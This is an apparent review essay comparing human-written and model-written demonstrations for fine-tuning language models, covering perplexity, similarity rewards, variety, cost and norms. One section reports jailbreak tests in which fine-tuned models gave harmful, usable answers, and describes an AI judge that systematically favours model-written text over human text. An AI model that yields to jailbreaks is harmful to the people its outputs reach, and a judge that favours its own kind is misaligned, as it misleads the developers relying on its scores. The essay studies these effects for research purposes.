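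Low perplexity does not always identify the best demonstrations. In one test by Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Mistral 7B learned school mathematics from two sets of correct solutions. It reached 62.7% accuracy with step-by-step solutions and 59.2% with Claude's direct ones, although it found the direct ones more predictable (1.96 against 2.09). Perplexity also depends on exact wording, so an answer that says what the model would have said, in other words, can look unfamiliar. Ren and colleagues argue that familiarity should instead be

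$$F(\hat{y}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[s(y, \hat{y})\big]$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the candidate demonstration, $y$ a response from the model and $s$ their similarity in meaning.

The practical version, self-aligned perplexity, approximates this by putting the model's own answer to one question into the prompt as an example of style, then measuring the model's perplexity on a candidate answer to another question. For the two sets above, this gives 2.26 for the step-by-step solutions and 2.45 for the direct ones, which ranks them correctly.

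Ren and colleagues used 50 examples per task to choose among several ways of having GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or Claude write the responses. Average accuracy with the chosen methods was 64.2%, compared with 63.5% for the best single method and 63.0% for the average one. The choice mattered much more on some tasks. In a test of software tool use, Qwen 2.5 scored 45.7% with one set of responses and 33.9% with another. All the responses came from models that had seen the correct answer, so the study does not test whether familiarity explains differences between human and synthetic data.

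Lewis and colleagues tested familiarity in another way. For each passage from the television manual, they had one question and answer from GPT-4o and one from Llama 3. They built two datasets, each with half its examples from each model. One favoured examples that were relatively predictable to Llama 3, and the other favoured the less predictable ones. Llama 3 scored 91.0% for factual accuracy after training on the first and 88.3% after training on the second. Because both datasets used the same models and passages, this is good evidence that familiarity matters, though the less predictable examples may also have differed in quality.

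Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation. A model's own unselected responses are the most familiar text it can train on, but it learns nothing from them on average. In the television experiment, GPT-4o's corrections added information to Llama 3's answers. A reward model can also add information by selecting among the model's own responses, which keeps the text familiar. This is a good theoretical argument for training a model on its own responses after a reward model has selected them.

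If unfamiliar wording makes human text hard to imitate, it may be better to reward a model for expressing the same meaning. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) takes this approach. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses. A separate model turns each response, and an existing reference response, into a vector that represents its meaning. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Unlike the SFT loss, this reward hardly changes when the policy uses a synonym.

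The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, using the smaller of two models for the vectors. Each dataset had 100,000 examples.

| Base model and dataset | Imitation (SFT) | Similarity reward | SFT, then similarity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 | 4.1% | 8.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tülu 3 | 8.3% | 16.4% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, Tülu 3 | 14.1% | 19.1% | 19.4% |
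| Llama 3.1 8B, Infinity Instruct | 14.9% | 11.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Infinity Instruct | 21.0% | 26.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, Infinity Instruct | 37.1% | 35.9% | 45.3% |

Rewarding similarity to the reference responses beat imitating them in four of six cases, and doing both was best in five. But the reward can miss important details, since two responses can mean nearly the same thing when only one follows the required format. On IFEval, which tests precise instructions such as writing exactly three paragraphs, Llama scored 58.4% after imitating the Tülu 3 responses and only 20.6% after training with the similarity reward.

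Many of the reference responses that Wang and colleagues call human-labelled came from models. *Tulu 3* (2024) explains that its developers kept existing responses by people or leading models, and used GPT-4o to answer prompts that had no response or only one from a weaker model. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using a reference response, whether a person or a model wrote it. Training with the similarity reward also took more compute, because the policy had to generate eight responses to each prompt.

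### Variety and rare cases

Of these studies, Schaffelder and Gatt's compared human and synthetic responses most directly. They fine-tuned the 8- and 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 on the Dolly prompts, paired with responses from people, from one model or from four models.

The human responses varied more than the synthetic ones. They scored 89 on a 0-to-100 scale of lexical variety, while the averages for small, medium and large models were between 80 and 82. The human vocabulary also grew faster as the amount of text increased. The gap in variety of meaning was much smaller, with human responses scoring 0.97 and synthetic ones 0.95 on a scale where 0 means that all responses are alike.

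These differences partly carried over to the trained models. Schaffelder and Gatt used the original 8B model's perplexity to measure how predictable the new models' output was. The average was 1.30 for the original model's own output, 1.26 for the model trained on those responses, 1.38 for the model trained on four models' responses and 2.68 for the model trained on human ones. Training on one model's responses narrowed the output slightly, and adding other models' responses reversed this. The model trained on four models' responses also predicted new human text better than the original did.

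Higher perplexity can reflect errors as well as variety, so these figures do not show that the human-trained model was better. The human responses were also about a third as long as the synthetic ones. Dolly is a weak representative of human writing, given how poorly it did against OpenAssistant's data.

Feuer and Hegde found no benefit from mixing responses from different models. On their benchmarks, a student trained on a mixture did about as well as the average of students trained on each source. They also found that responses were unusually similar even across models from different companies. The two papers measured different things, so both results could hold. Mixing models may preserve some variety in wording without improving the average answer.

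In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) gradually replaced human examples with synthetic ones in datasets for fact-checking and question answering. Performance changed little until they replaced the last tenth, when it dropped sharply. These tasks have narrower answers than open conversation, and no reward model selected the synthetic examples. If the pattern holds more widely, keeping a few human demonstrations would avoid much of the risk of using none.

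Synthetic data can cover unusual cases well when a developer knows what to ask for. For Tülu 3, developers wrote 33 example instructions covering 25 kinds of requirement, such as a word limit. GPT-4o expanded these into about 30,000 examples, using a different persona for each to keep them varied. The team also used personas to make mathematics and coding examples. The 8B model scored 72.8% on IFEval when trained with all this persona data and 53.6% when trained without it.

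It is harder to ask a model for cases that nobody has thought of, but real users' prompts supply some of them, even when a model writes the responses. *Tulu 3* reports that its model's AlpacaEval score fell from 12.4% to 7.5% when WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models, was removed from the training data. This also reduced the amount of data, so the loss of varied prompts may not explain the whole drop.

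Selection can make rare cases even rarer in the training data if the reward model underrates unusual but correct responses. A person can write a demonstration for a rare medical or legal situation directly, without relying on a generator to produce the right response or a reward model to score it highly.

### Safety and the judge's preferences

Fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken an assistant's refusals. Schaffelder and Gatt tested this by asking their fine-tuned models harmful questions combined with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rated the harmfulness and quality of each response, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Responses that scored at least 4 on both were the most worrying, because they were harmful and clear enough to use.

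For the 8B models, 39.4% of all responses fell into this group. The version trained on its own earlier responses, one of four, produced 36.3% of them. If each version answered the same number of questions, about 57% of the self-trained version's responses were in this group, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three. Human demonstrations also weakened refusals badly, but the harmful responses were more often low quality.

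For the 70B model, dangerous responses were less common when the demonstrations came from a single medium-sized model than from a single small one. When several models wrote the demonstrations, dangerous responses became more common as the writers got larger. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that several large models may give conflicting signals about what to refuse, but they did not test this explanation.

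These results concern assistants that already had safety training. ALMoST starts from a pretrained model, which has no trained refusals to lose, so it matters more whether the demonstrations include good refusals. In the Tülu 3 experiments, removing the safety examples lowered the 8B model's average safety score from 93.1% to 74.7%. Developers can add safety examples to human or synthetic data.

The quality ratings in the jailbreak test may also be biased against the model trained on human text. In a separate experiment, Schaffelder and Gatt used the same judge, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, to compare news summaries by four models with the human summary of each article. The models' average preference score was 0.620 higher than the human summaries' average. With four models and one human writer, the highest possible difference is 0.625, so the judge almost never preferred the human summary.

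The human summaries may have been worse, but fine-tuning the judge on Dolly's human responses reduced the gap to 0.498. For the 8B model, the same training reduced the gap from 0.558 to about zero and nearly eliminated the model's preference for its own summaries over other writers'. Training on synthetic responses reduced both much less.

This bias could affect any method in which a model chooses demonstrations. If a developer used the 70B judge to pick the best response from a mixture of human and synthetic ones, the judge might reject nearly all the human ones for reasons unrelated to their content. The chosen demonstrations would then get higher scores from the same judge, and a model trained on them could become a similarly biased judge.

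### Which comparisons tested selection

The next table shows how the synthetic responses were chosen and what else differed in each comparison.

| Comparison | Human responses | Synthetic responses | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMoST against Dolly and OpenAssistant | Yes | Chosen by a synthetic reward model | Base model and prompts |
| Mathematics and code with PaLM 2 | Yes | Kept if they passed a check | Possibly the number of solutions |
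| News summaries with Llama 2 | Yes | Chosen by word overlap with human summaries | Number of summaries |
| Dolly prompts with Llama 3.1 | Yes | All responses from one or four models | Length |
| Television manual with Llama 3 | Questions only | All answers, corrected by GPT-4o | Questions, number and length |
| AI feedback against imitation of GPT-4 | No | All responses from the teacher | Training method |
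| Humanities and social sciences with Qwen3 | Web documents tidied by a model | All answers that passed earlier checks | Length |

Only ALMoST compared human demonstrations with ones chosen by a synthetic reward model, and the models trained on each started from different base models. The mathematics and summary experiments had both human and selected responses, but the selection relied on correct answers or human summaries. AlpacaFarm measured how much of the benefit of a reward model's selection remains after fine-tuning, but did not compare the result with training on human demonstrations. The evidence that distilled or verified data can match human data is therefore much stronger than the evidence for ALMoST's method.

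A better experiment would start with a few thousand prompts and careful human responses to them. A model would write four more responses to each prompt, and researchers would ask both the human writers and the model for similar lengths. They would then train four copies of one pretrained model, each on a different set of responses: the human ones, randomly chosen synthetic ones, the synthetic ones with the highest reward scores, and the longest synthetic ones. Comparing the copies trained on the highest-scoring and longest responses would show whether the reward model does more than favour length. People would judge the copies' responses before and after the same reinforcement learning, without knowing which copy wrote which response. With 800 test prompts, each win rate would have a standard error of about 1.8 points.

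### Cost, information and values

Synthetic demonstrations take far less time to produce than human ones. Feuer and Hegde estimate that generating their dataset of more than 50 million conversations took 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. That is less than a second of one chip's time per conversation. Sampling four candidates and scoring them would still take only seconds, while a person needs minutes to write even a short summary.

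Judging responses usually takes people less effort than writing them, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a language model can need more compute to compare two responses than to write one, because it has to process both candidates as well as the prompt. This is another reason to have a strong model write demonstrations when one is available.

The low cost of synthetic demonstrations matters less if a small number of demonstrations is enough. When Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B on GPT-3.5's responses, using 10% of the prompts gave nearly the same result as using all of them. However, Feuer and Hegde found that adding data generated by most models kept improving results up to 500,000 conversations, and the Tülu 3 team found that more data greatly improved performance in mathematics. A few thousand human demonstrations may be enough to teach an assistant's general manner, but they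 are unlikely to cover every skill a developer wants to improve.

The best argument for synthetic demonstrations is that people are inconsistent and often write worse responses than good models. Meta found that Llama 2's responses were often competitive with those its annotators wrote, and models have improved greatly since 2023, so a developer may now struggle to find affordable writers who can do better on ordinary requests. Model-written responses are also easier to revise. A developer that changes its policy on medical advice can regenerate every affected demonstration in a day, while human writers would need new instructions and weeks to rewrite them.

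The best argument for human demonstrations is that people know things no model has learned. A nurse may know how a particular hospital handles an unusual case, and a speaker of a small language may know which polite phrase would sound cold. A reward model can't select a response that uses this knowledge if the generator never writes one. But these people don't have to write polished demonstrations. The results of *HSS-Synth* suggest that a model could turn rough notes into good responses, and those of *RLSR* suggest that a short human answer could serve as a target for reinforcement learning.

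Demonstrations also teach norms, such as when to refuse, how firmly to disagree and which opinions to treat as open. InstructGPT's demonstrations reflected its contractors and OpenAI's instructions to them, so human data does not automatically represent the public. Distilled demonstrations carry over the norms of the teacher's developer, and adding more teachers may not broaden those norms much because different models give similar responses. In ALMoST, the norms came from a few example conversations and from the people who voted on StackExchange. Developers who want an assistant to reflect a wider group have to get members of that group to write demonstrations, judge responses or set the principles that a synthetic reward model applies.
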